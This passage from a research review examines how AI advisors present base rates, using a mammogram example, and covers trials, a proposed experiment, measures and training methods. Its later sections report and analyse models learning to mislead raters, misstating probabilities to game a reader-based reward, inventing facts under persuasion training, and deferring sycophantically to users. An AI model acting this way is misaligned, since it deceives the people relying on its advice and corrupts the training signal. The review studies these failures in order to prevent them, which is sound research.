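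Uneven dropout makes the result less certain. In the group without AI, 94% of the people who started finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use the chatbot and 65% of those with the reflective version. People who dropped out differed from those who stayed, for instance in age. BIT calculated that, under the worst assumptions about dropout, some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse.

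The chatbot's help also depended on the quality of its advice, and the benefit didn't last. In a scenario about magazine subscriptions, the chatbot recognised a decoy (an option that exists only to make a more expensive one look good) but still recommended the expensive option because of the comparison the decoy was meant to create. People who had to use the chatbot fell for the decoy more than people without it. When BIT later took the chatbot away and gave everyone new versions of two of the problems, those who had used it did no better than those who had not. BIT didn't repeat the taxi problem, so we don't know whether people learned anything about base rates.

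No later trial seems to have given people base rates from a chatbot and changed only where in the answer they appeared.

### Letting people choose the reference class

An advisor could also let the user choose which base rate to look at. Schoenegger and colleagues describe one such method, Human Forest, by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues. Forecasters define their own reference classes, search a database of past cases and see the base rate for each class before they make a forecast. The forecasters were more accurate than the statistical models they competed with. The method predates chatbots, and it needs a database that covers the right kind of case.

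A person who has chosen the group knows what the base rate refers to, which is hard to tell from a percentage alone. When many forecasters choose different groups, averaging their forecasts also limits the error from any one poorly matched group. One of the 38 prompts told a model to do something similar, using several reference classes weighted by how informative they were about the case, but it improved the Brier score by only 0.004, less than "Base Rate First" did.

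A chatbot with access to good records could let the woman with the mammogram try different groups and see how much her probability depends on the choice. But she might stop at the group with the most reassuring probability, so the chatbot would still have to tell her which one fits her best.

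## How can the order of an AI's answer be tested?

The most direct test would take one answer from an AI advisor and change only the position of the base rate. Nobody has run the design proposed below.

### A proposed experiment

Participants judge 16 short cases, such as the woman with the mammogram, a job applicant or a machine that may be faulty. For each case, they read a description and an advisor's answer, then state the probability of the outcome. The answers come in four orders:

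| Group | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate first | base rate | neutral sentence | case details | conclusion |
| Case details first | case details | neutral sentence | base rate | conclusion |
| Base rate at both ends | base rate | case details | conclusion | base rate |
| Conclusion first | conclusion | neutral sentence | one of the two facts | the other fact |

Every version uses the same sentences, word for word. One version also repeats the base rate, which makes it longer, so the others include a neutral sentence of equal length, such as one on how a mammogram works.

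Each participant sees only one order, chosen at random, because someone who saw several might start looking for the base rate. Half the people assigned to each order state their own probability before they see the advisor's answer, and the other half don't. This makes eight groups.

The cases also vary in whether the base rate and the case details agree. The researchers combine four base rates (1%, 10%, 40% and 80%) with four likelihood ratios (8, 3, 1/3 and 1/8). In half of the 16 combinations they agree, as when a disease is rare and the test is negative. In the other half they conflict, as in the mammogram example.

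The other factor is whether the advisor is right. Its conclusion is right if it follows from the facts by Bayes' rule and the base rate comes from a suitable group, so 7.5% can be right even if the woman turns out to have cancer. Each participant gets two wrong conclusions, in cases that differ from person to person. In one, the advisor mentions the 1% base rate but ignores it and concludes 89%. In the other, the advisor uses the rate for routine screening, although the description says the woman attends a clinic for women with a strong family history. This second mistake is more realistic for current models, and a participant who spots it should give a higher probability than the advisor does.

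Participants earn more for accurate probabilities. If the researchers pay by the Brier score, participants do best by reporting their honest estimates. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* explains that the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, only when people state the true probability. The payment also has to make reading worthwhile. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe an invented study in which people read a weather chart and decide whether to salt a car park. Someone who ignored the chart and always chose the option that was better on average would earn 92 cents per decision, and someone who used it perfectly would earn 94.3 cents. Few people will study a chart for an extra 2.3 cents, and researchers can calculate this difference before recruiting anyone.

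### What to measure

Every obvious measure can look good while the reader is badly wrong. If the true probability is $q$ and the reader says $p$, her expected Brier score is

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

For the woman with the mammogram, a perfect answer has a Brier score of about 0.069. Readers who say 0% and 15% both score 0.075, but the one who says 0% may skip her follow-up. The score also depends on how common the disease is, so it can rank two tests differently in different populations for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, as Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) explain in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

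The experiment should therefore also measure what readers would do and how much harm their mistakes would cause. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, favour a measure called net benefit, which counts the cancers found and subtracts something for each needless procedure. Suppose missing a cancer is as bad as 50 needless follow-ups. If all 107 women with positive results go for follow-up, the net benefit is 8 cancers found minus 99/50, or about 6 per 1,000 women screened. If only half go, it is about 3. But a woman who believes her risk is 80% and a woman who believes it is 7.5% will both go, so net benefit is the same for both, even if the first spends the weeks before her appointment believing she probably has cancer.

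The prior weight, estimated by regression as before, has a different weakness. A reader can get a perfect weight of 1 by ignoring the test and repeating the base rate, or by copying the advisor's correct conclusions. If the advisor is always right, no regression can distinguish copying from reasoning, because the log odds of the advisor's conclusion exactly equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. The wrong conclusions help detect copying, since a reader who copies them will answer 89%.

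It would also help to ask participants a week later, without the advisor, to estimate the risk for a woman with the same positive result but a base rate of 10%. Someone who only remembers "7.5%" will repeat it instead of giving a higher estimate. This result shouldn't outweigh the other measures, because a patient can make a good decision and later forget the explanation.

The usual measures of reliance count mistakes corrected and right answers kept, so they depend on whether the AI turned out to be correct. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this produces contradictions. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they would have done better by following it more. Yet studies that find this often blame the loss on people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they followed it too much. The measures also count all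 mistakes equally, whether the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right or one was far more reliable.

The time people spend is easy to record but hard to interpret. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. This could be a sensible way to save time or a lapse in attention.

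Confidence is a worse guide than accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when people saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

Clinical studies seldom collect enough measures to check them against each other. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Of these, 73% measured performance, usually as accuracy, 44% measured attitudes such as trust, and 40% measured actions such as accepting the AI's advice, but only five studies measured all three. One study compared showing the AI's recommendation before and after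 the clinician's own judgment, and it found better performance when the AI came first.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

If people do badly with one of the orders, they may have overlooked the base rate, or noticed it but used it badly. Wu and colleagues separate these failures by comparing people with an ideal user who has the same information and applies Bayes' rule perfectly. They study charts, but the method works for sentences too.

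In this example, women with positive mammograms come equally from groups with 1% and 10% base rates. The table gives average Brier scores for four readers.

| Reader | Answer for the 1% group | Answer for the 10% group | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 7.5% | 47% | 0.16 |
| Knows only the average for both groups | 27% | 27% | 0.20 |
| Anna | 89% | 89% | 0.58 |
| Ben | 45% | 73% | 0.26 |

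Ben learned something from the base rates, since his answers differ between the groups, even though he scores worse than someone who says 27% every time. A researcher who knew his habits could recover the ideal score by translating his 45% into 7.5% and his 73% into 47%. Ben has therefore lost no information, and his whole gap of 0.10 comes from misusing it. Anna gives the same answers for both groups, so the best anyone could do with them is to say 27% for everyone. Of her gap of 0.42, 0.04 comes from lost information and 0.38 from misuse.

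Anna has to notice the base rate, and its position in the answer might affect whether she does. Ben needs someone to do the multiplication for him, so moving a sentence won't help. If the proposed experiment finds that order affects how much information readers miss but not whether they misuse it, the designer should correct the order and also state the conclusion.

The benchmark is exact in this experiment because the researchers choose the base rates and likelihood ratios. With real X-rays or criminal cases, they would have to estimate the benchmark from data, and an estimate from too few cases can overstate how well an ideal user would perform.

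Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to following advice. Their ideal user sees the person's first judgment and the AI's recommendation, and picks whichever is more likely to be right in each case. A second ideal user must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but chooses the best cases for doing so. The difference in performance between the two is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest of the person's loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

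Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions in which people followed the AI too often. They calculate that this did little harm to people's performance, and that following the AI on the wrong questions did far more. They also reanalysed a 2021 experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, which had found no clear difference in accuracy between judging first and seeing the AI first. People who judged first followed the AI closer to the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Asking people to commit first might have the same mixed effect in the proposed experiment.

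People can also fail to use information that an AI gives them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the useful information about whether videos were deepfakes was contained in different judgments. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of it and people's own judgments about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%.

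### How many people it takes

The effect of moving a sentence is probably small. A reasonable target is a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is 5 percentage points if people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

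people. For $d = 0.2$, this is about 390. Four orders then need about 1,560 people, or 195 in each of the eight groups.

That sample is large enough for one comparison chosen in advance, which should be base rate first against case details first. Comparing every order with every other takes six comparisons, and correcting for the extra chances of a false alarm raises the number to about 605 people per order. Learning whether the effect of order depends on committing first takes far more people, because detecting a difference of 0.2 between two effects needs about 785 in each of the eight groups, or 6,280 in all.

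Averaging each person's judgments over 16 cases cuts the number of people needed per order from 390 to about 135, if one person's errors on different cases correlate at 0.3. But Schwarz and colleagues found that people use a base rate more when it changes from one judgment to the next, so participants may learn from the later cases what the experiment is about. It is safer to recruit 390 people per order, run the main comparison on the first case alone, and use the other 15 to measure the prior weight and the wrong conclusions.

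Few studies are this large. The median study in the review by Jackson and colleagues had 86 participants, even after the review excluded 222 papers with fewer than 30. A study of 86 people split into two groups has about a 15% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, and can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 or more. The larger experiments by Cohen and colleagues had 20 people in each group, which is enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.9 or more. They found no significant difference in accuracy between several ways of supporting people on visual puzzles, but small or even moderate differences could still exist.

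### Predicting designs nobody has tested

Order is only one of a designer's choices. An advisor could also round its probabilities, or give them only when it is confident. Testing every combination would take too many people, so Agarwal and colleagues developed a way to predict from a single experiment how a design will perform.

They start by measuring $V(x)$, the share of cases that people classify correctly after seeing an AI say that the probability is $x$. Given $V$ and a calibrated AI, the predicted accuracy of a new design is

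$$\sum_x (\text{share of cases in which people see } x) \times V(x)$$

In one experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true or false, with help from GPT-4o. When the AI gave a 50% probability that a statement was true, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment added information. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

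The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five designs, then tested the designs on new participants, who made 80,000 judgments. One design, called Stoplight, sorted statements into low, middle and high probability bands and showed people only the average for the band (24%, 57% or 81%). Its predicted accuracy was 73.2% and its measured accuracy was 72.5%. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The best design let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest along with the AI's probability. It was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who judged every case with the AI's help.

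The method alone can't test the effect of order because it assumes that only the probability matters, not how the AI words it. Under that assumption, two answers that both give 7.5% must work equally well. The researchers avoided this problem by always showing the AI's assessment as a bare number. The proposed experiment could instead measure $V$ separately for each order. If the four curves coincide, order doesn't matter for accuracy. If they differ, the formula gives how each order would perform with a different mix of cases or a better AI.

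This would be useful because AI advisors improve faster than researchers can run trials. Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They needed the newer model's probabilities but no new participants. They estimated that the best way of combining people with the newer model would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

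### Unrealistic cases and unrealistic errors

In half of the proposed experiment's cases, the base rate and the case details point to different answers, a much larger share than people usually encounter. Of 1,000 women screened, 893 test negative, and for them the result and the low base rate agree. Suppose putting the base rate first improves estimates by 6 points when the facts conflict and does nothing when they agree. The average gain would be 3 points in the experiment but about 0.6 across all the women screened. But women with positive results are probably much more likely to ask a chat assistant about them. The researchers should report the two kinds of case separately, so that a hospital can weight them by the questions its patients ask.

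The advisor's error rate can reverse the result. Suppose opening with the conclusion improves people's estimates by 6 points when the conclusion is right and worsens them by 10 when it is wrong. If the advisor is wrong 40% of the time, as in the larger experiments by Cohen and colleagues, opening with the conclusion worsens estimates by 0.4 points on average (0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10 = −0.4). If the advisor is wrong 10% of the time, opening with the conclusion improves them by 4.4 points. Reweighting the results afterward doesn't fully correct for this, because people who keep seeing mistakes trust the advisor less. The proposal therefore includes only two errors in 16 cases.

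A participant who imagines having a positive mammogram is calmer than a woman who has just received one. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics, and 12 used simulated AI systems whose advice the researchers controlled. If the online experiment finds an effect, a hospital could vary the order of information within correct answers on its patient portal and record who comes back for follow-up, but it couldn't give patients wrong conclusions.

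### Simulated participants

Simulating participants with language models costs far less than recruiting 1,560 people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well this works. In a comparison covering 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. This is a serious problem for a study of sentence order, because order may well make no difference. Simulated participants also tend to exaggerate effects and to vary less than people do.

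The mammogram problem is a particularly bad one to simulate. Hullman and colleagues warn that a model's success on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on new tasks if the first task was in its training data. Textbooks and papers have repeated the problem and the wrong answers people typically give for decades, so a model can reproduce those answers without simulating anyone's reasoning.

Simulated patients also behave unlike real ones in conversation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes an experiment in which people consulted a chatbot about a medical scenario and decided what to do, and models then took their place. The simulated patients did better on average, but their average scores only weakly predicted those of real people. Their choices also varied little. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the ten simulated patients were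 all right or all wrong about what to do. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* reports that simulation works best for groups whose members respond alike and worst for groups whose members differ. The effect of order may well depend on differences between people, for instance between nurses and patients.

Simulated participants are more useful before the experiment starts. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to find faults in a draft, reading the models' reasoning to check that they all interpret a question as the researchers intended. This could catch a phrase such as "8 times as common" that some readers take to mean an 80% risk.

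Another option is to combine a small human sample with a large simulated one. Researchers give both the same cases, measure how far the simulated answers are from the human ones, and correct the larger simulated sample by that amount. Hullman and colleagues show that, under explicit assumptions, this can give valid estimates with fewer people than an all-human experiment. How many fewer depends on how well the models predict real answers. If they predict them as weakly as the simulated patients did, the experiment will still need nearly all of its 1,560 people.

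## How could a model be trained to present base rates well?

Even if an experiment identifies the best way to present a base rate, the designer still has to get a model to write that way about every disease, job applicant and faulty machine that users ask about. Less demanding methods teach the model what a good answer looks like. The most demanding one rewards the model when readers of its answers arrive at accurate probabilities.

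### Instructions and templates

The easiest method is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation. It might tell the model to give the base rate and its source, then the strength of the case details, then the probability, and to add that it already includes the base rate. The designer tries the instruction on sample questions and revises it. The model doesn't change, so the designer can undo a mistake in minutes.

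Other instructions in the same prompt can interfere. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a template for step-by-step reasoning stopped working when the prompt made the model put its conclusion first, so it had to commit to an answer before working it out.

A template with a slot for the base rate encourages the model to fill the slot every time, even when it doesn't know the number. The designer can tell the model to leave the slot empty in that case, but this works only if the model recognises when it doesn't know.

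### Fine-tuning on good answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the designer collects questions with well-structured answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. The model then follows the structure without being told to. But it learns to imitate the examples, and a well-structured answer with a wrong number looks much like one with the right number. A model trained on a thousand answers that start with "About 1 in 100 people like you" will learn to start that way whether or not it knows the rate.

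One remedy is to build the training examples from what the model already knows. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each question many times. A second model then summarised the answers in one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the answers named one band and 5% another, the summary expressed roughly that much confidence in each. The researchers then fine-tuned the first model on these summaries.

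A model could be trained to match its confidence in a base rate to how consistently it gives that figure. If it gives 1% in 18 of 20 attempts, it can state the figure fairly firmly, but if its answers range from 0.2% to 5%, it should say it is unsure. Consistent answers can still be wrong, though, because a model can repeat a common error in every attempt.

### Training on raters' preferences

Chatbot developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. The designer doesn't have to define a good answer, but the chatbot learns to give whatever answers the raters like.

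Raters may like an answer that leaves them with the wrong belief. They may prefer "You're almost certainly fine" to three sentences about screening statistics, even though it omits that the woman's risk has risen from 1% to 7.5%. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback raised people's approval of answers without necessarily making the answers more correct, and made wrong answers more convincing to the people checking them.

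Reward models tend to favour direct answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by adding phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the right answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Several newer models also penalised correct answers for being long, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for an earlier preference for length. A base rate makes an answer longer and often makes its conclusion sound less certain, so both biases could lead a chatbot trained with such models to leave it out.

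Stating a base rate as a plain number may avoid the bias against hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters disliked weak wording but showed no preference for emphatic wording. "8 of every 107 women with this result have breast cancer" is a firm statement about an uncertain matter. Nobody seems to have checked whether reward models treat it as a hedge.

The order of information in an answer can also bias the raters used in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists primacy and recency effects among the biases that could distort raters' judgments. If raters give the last sentence too much weight, they may favour answers that end on a confident conclusion, and the chatbot will learn to end that way.

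Fein and colleagues removed much of a reward model's bias against hedging by finding the corresponding pattern in the model's internal activity and subtracting it. The method didn't work well for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which is at least as serious a problem for an advisor whose user arrives with a guess of 80%.

### Rewarding the reader's judgment

Instead of asking whether people like an answer, a developer can check what they believe after reading it. The training goes like this:

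1. Take a case with a known outcome, such as a woman with a positive mammogram whose later tests showed no cancer.
2. The model, which doesn't know the outcome, writes an answer.
3. A human or simulated reader reads the answer and states a probability.
4. The model receives a reward that depends on how close this probability was to the outcome.
5. Training makes answers with high rewards more probable, and the process repeats over many cases.

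Band and colleagues introduced a reinforcement learning method for training models to be linguistically calibrated, which means that people who read a model's text can make calibrated forecasts. Events these readers consider 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Because the reward is based on the reader's forecast, the model can express uncertainty in any words that help readers forecast well.

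Researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model even in 2024. A program turned trivia questions into open-ended requests for a paragraph on the topic, and the model wrote the paragraph. A simulated reader then listed every possible answer to the trivia question that the paragraph mentioned and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Compared with readers of a version trained only to be factually correct, this model's readers made forecasts that were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, it also held for science questions unlike those in training.

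The model could still be wrong. When asked for a biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer born in South Africa, it wrote that it was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland.

The reward could also be the negative Brier score, which is easier to follow by hand. Suppose the woman turns out not to have cancer, so the outcome is 0. If the model's answer led the reader to say 0.4, the reward is −(0.4 − 0)² = −0.16. If it led the reader to say 0.1, the reward is higher, at −0.01.

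That doesn't make it the better answer, because perhaps 40 of every 100 women in her position do have cancer and she was one of the other 60. The table shows the rewards for both estimates.

| Reader's estimate | No cancer | Cancer | Average if 10 in 100 have cancer | Average if 40 in 100 have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 0.4 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

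If 40 in 100 have cancer, then in 60 of the 100 cases the honest answer gets a worse reward than the answer that led to 0.1. It scores higher only on average, because the other answer loses so much in the remaining 40. Similarly, Xu et al. (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a 70% forecast is calibrated only in aggregate, since about 30% of such events should not happen. They warn that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to produce reasoning that rationalises the outcome.

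When an outcome is rare, it takes many cases for the more accurate answer to reliably earn a higher average reward. If the correct chance of cancer is 7.5%, an answer that leaves readers at 0.5% gets a slightly better reward than the correct answer for every woman without cancer, and more than nine in ten of the women don't have it. By a rough calculation, it takes over 200 cases for the correct answer's advantage in average reward to reach twice the statistical noise.

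The logarithmic reward helps here. On average, leaving readers at 0.5% instead of 7.5% makes the Brier score about 7% worse and the logarithmic score about 50% worse, because the logarithm punishes near-certainty that turns out to be wrong very heavily. If missed cancers are the main worry, that is a good reason to use it. (Its drawback is that a single reader who says 0% about a woman with cancer produces an infinite penalty, so the designer has to cap it.)

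A designer can make up cases with known base rates and likelihood ratios, then score readers' estimates against the correct probability. This avoids most of the noise that comes from scoring against outcomes, so the model would learn from every case. However, the training would include only cases simplified enough for someone to calculate that probability.

### What came after

Researchers have worked on two parts of the idea. Some studied the model's confidence in its own answers. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model with a version of the Brier score, which rewards the model for stating a confidence close to its true chance of being right. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to attach numerical confidence to the statements in a long answer. Neither fully meets the woman's need, because a model can be 95% confident, and correct, that her probability of cancer is 7.5%, and she may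 still misunderstand the 7.5%.

Other methods included a simulated reader in training. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models against a simulated listener that accepted or rejected each answer, so that the models learned to sound confident only when they were right. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) used three language models in place of a human audience to judge how confident an answer would seem.

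*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor and the strongest evidence that the approach can work on people. Participants had to decide whether a short social media post came from a person or an AI, with the help of a few tips from a model, such as "Look for informal emotive language". The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who were right only 51.3% of the time. They used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts what people will decide after reading a given post and set of tips. The model then wrote eight sets of tips for each post, and training favoured those that the simulator predicted would lead more people to the right decision.

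The researchers tested the result on 1,277 new people. When judging whether posts were AI-written, readers with the trained tips were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for readers without tips. In a second task, guessing a US politician's party from a speech, the trained tips raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%. The researchers also trained a model on 18,891 human preferences between tips. Readers given that model's tips were no better at spotting AI-written posts than readers who saw only the post.

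Part of the gain may come from tips that hint at the answer. Before training, the tips mostly pointed toward human authorship, regardless of who wrote the post. After training, 81% of the tips on AI-written posts pointed toward AI. A reader who follows such a hint gets the right answer without learning much about how AI writes. Readers' decisions improved, but that doesn't show that they understood the evidence better.

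### Readers who are too rational

Using a language model to simulate the reader would be faster than collecting thousands of human judgments (Shu and colleagues took four months), but the simulated reader may not neglect base rates. If it applies Bayes' rule correctly, it reaches 7.5% from all six orders of the three sentences. Every order then gets the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them.

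Several studies suggest this would happen to some degree. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) cites findings that language models assume people are more rational than they are. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that models could reproduce some human biases, but they mostly missed how those biases changed when people were under mental strain, as a frightened patient is.

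Shu and colleagues tested the shortcut by repeating their training with decisions from a language model instructed to act like a human reader. The simulated readers were right 76.4% of the time with the original tips, far more often than people, probably because the model could already recognise AI writing. Real people were right 55.2% of the time with tips trained on the simulated readers, compared with 63.8% with tips trained on human decisions.

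Band and colleagues had an easier task because they told their readers to ignore their prior knowledge. The simulated reader mostly had to find a percentage in a paragraph and copy it. The woman with the mammogram has her own guess, and a simulator that leaves it out will overestimate how readily she will accept the 7.5% figure.

So a designer who wants to train a model to present base rates well needs human data, with the order randomized and readers' first estimates recorded. The experiment proposed in the previous section would produce about 25,000 judgments, a little more than Shu and colleagues collected, but that might still be too few. Given two sets of tips for the same post, their simulator picked the one that worked better only 64% of the time, or 72% when the two differed by at least 25 percentage points. A simulator this inaccurate could easily miss an order effect of five points.

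### The right number for the wrong reason

Even with a perfect simulator, the reward depends only on the reader's final estimate, not on whether the text is true. Suppose the correct probability is 7.5%, a reader first guesses 12%, and she moves halfway toward whatever figure the advisor gives. If the advisor says 7.5%, she ends up at 9.75%. If it falsely says 3%, she ends up at exactly 7.5%, which earns a higher reward. Training could therefore teach the model to misstate probabilities to cancel out readers' biases.

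In practice this would go wrong quickly, since a nurse who trusts the advisor would believe the 3%. It would also be a lie. The designer should require the stated probability to match the one the model calculated, and let training change only the order and wording.

A model trained to persuade may learn to invent facts if nothing restrains it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in historical London trials. They gave each model a fixed list of evidence and rewarded it for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. When the juror was hard to convince, the models invented about one claim per trial at first and more than six after 100 steps of training. They also became worse at recognising their inventions as false.

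The Brier reward is safer than this one, because raising the reader's estimate improves the reward only when the outcome occurred. A model that can't tell how a case turned out does best by leading readers to the right probability. This fails if the model can recognise the case, for example because its training data mention the result. It can then argue for the known outcome with full confidence, earn a perfect reward each time, and carry the habit over to cases it doesn't know.

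Inventing a base rate would be especially useful to a model, because "about 1 in 100 women at this clinic" sounds authoritative and the reader can't check it. The best defence is to give no reward for a number without a source. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *ComplLLM*, where they trained a model to pick out findings that a decision-maker had missed. The model received no reward if any finding on its list did not appear in the source text. In a test with 232 people who judged whether conversations were toxic, accuracy was 60.9% with the model's findings and 49.8% without them. Another model judged which findings the source text supported, so its mistakes affected the reward. For base rates the check could be simpler, since a program can look the number up.

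Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining instructions on acceptable tactics, a few examples of honest argument, and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Teaching the model to detect fabrications didn't reliably help by itself.

### Giving way to the user's estimate

Training also has to address a problem seen in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the chatbot often repeated the diagnoses physicians had given it. Yielding to a user is sometimes right, because a user's opinion can be evidence. For example, a doctor's suspicion after an examination should be given some weight. But the woman's guess is based on the same positive result that the advisor has already used.

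Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy. They asked models for the probability of an outcome in three versions of a question: with no opinion, with a third person's opinion, and with the same opinion coming from the user. The shift from the second version to the third is the extra weight a model gives an opinion because it is the user's. They also asked each model for its prior and for how probable the evidence was if the outcome was true or false. They then calculated the posterior these numbers implied and measured how far the model's stated answer was from it.

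Every model the researchers tested gave the user's opinion extra weight, though the two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave it only a little. The researchers then trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two ways. BayesSFT is supervised fine-tuning on the answers that best fitted the model's own prior and evidence. BayesDPO shows the model pairs of answers and marks the one closer to Bayes' rule as preferred, without human ratings. The table gives the average shifts in log odds, and its last column shows how a shift of that total size would change the woman's 7.5%.

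| Llama 3.2 1B | Shift toward a third person's opinion | Extra shift if the opinion is the user's | 7.5% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 | 20% |
| After BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 15% |
| After BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 14% |

Both methods reduced errors in Bayesian reasoning and made the model less sycophantic by this measure. But BayesSFT reduced sycophancy mostly by making the model defer to everyone. The extra weight on the user's opinion nearly vanished, while the model began to shift a long way toward the opinion of a third person it knew only by first name. When the researchers averaged several answers per question, the total shift was larger after BayesSFT than before. BayesDPO looks like the better method, although results from one tiny model are weak evidence.

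A more basic problem for base rates is that the approach rewards a model for agreeing with its own prior, even if that prior is wrong. A model with a prior that half of all women at screening have cancer would be consistent if it told this woman her chance was 89%. The training would therefore need accurate base rates from outside the model.

Rewarding the model for the accuracy of the reader's judgment should also discourage it from giving in to her, because a woman who keeps her estimate of 80% usually earns the model a poor reward. This works only if the simulated reader can change her mind, since otherwise every answer gets the same reward, including one that agrees with her.

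### Should the order be fixed or vary?

No published work seems to train the order of an answer directly. Shu and colleagues came closest, but they fixed the format of the tips by hand and trained only their content. Their method could be extended to order by having the model write each answer in several orders and rewarding whichever one leaves readers closest to the truth. If every answer will use the same order, though, this training would be wasted effort. Three sentences have only six orders, so a designer can test all six on people and put the best one into a template.

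Training a model to choose the order is worthwhile only if the best order depends on the case or the reader. The belief-adjustment model suggests that it does, since it predicts that a nurse and a patient will react differently to the same text. Suppose 80% of users are patients who do better with the base rate last, 20% are nurses who do better with it first, and the gain is equally large for both. Always putting the base rate last suits 80% of users. A model that chooses the order for each user does better only if it guesses right more than 80% of the time, often from a single message. It will probably exceed 80% if it can ask whether the user works in medicine.

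Adapting to the case is easier than adapting to the person, because the advisor can work out what it needs. It can move the base rate to the end when no plausible rate would change the answer. If the user has already stated a guess, it can address that first. A designer can write these as rules and test each one separately, without training a model.

A model that chooses the order freely for each user is also harder to audit. Two women with the same result might get the same facts in different orders, one more alarming than the other, and it would be hard to tell whether the model was helping them understand or steering them. With a fixed order and a few written exceptions, a hospital can at least read the rules. It makes sense to start with a fixed order, record how readers' estimates change, and train a model to choose the order only if those records show that different readers need different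 ones.
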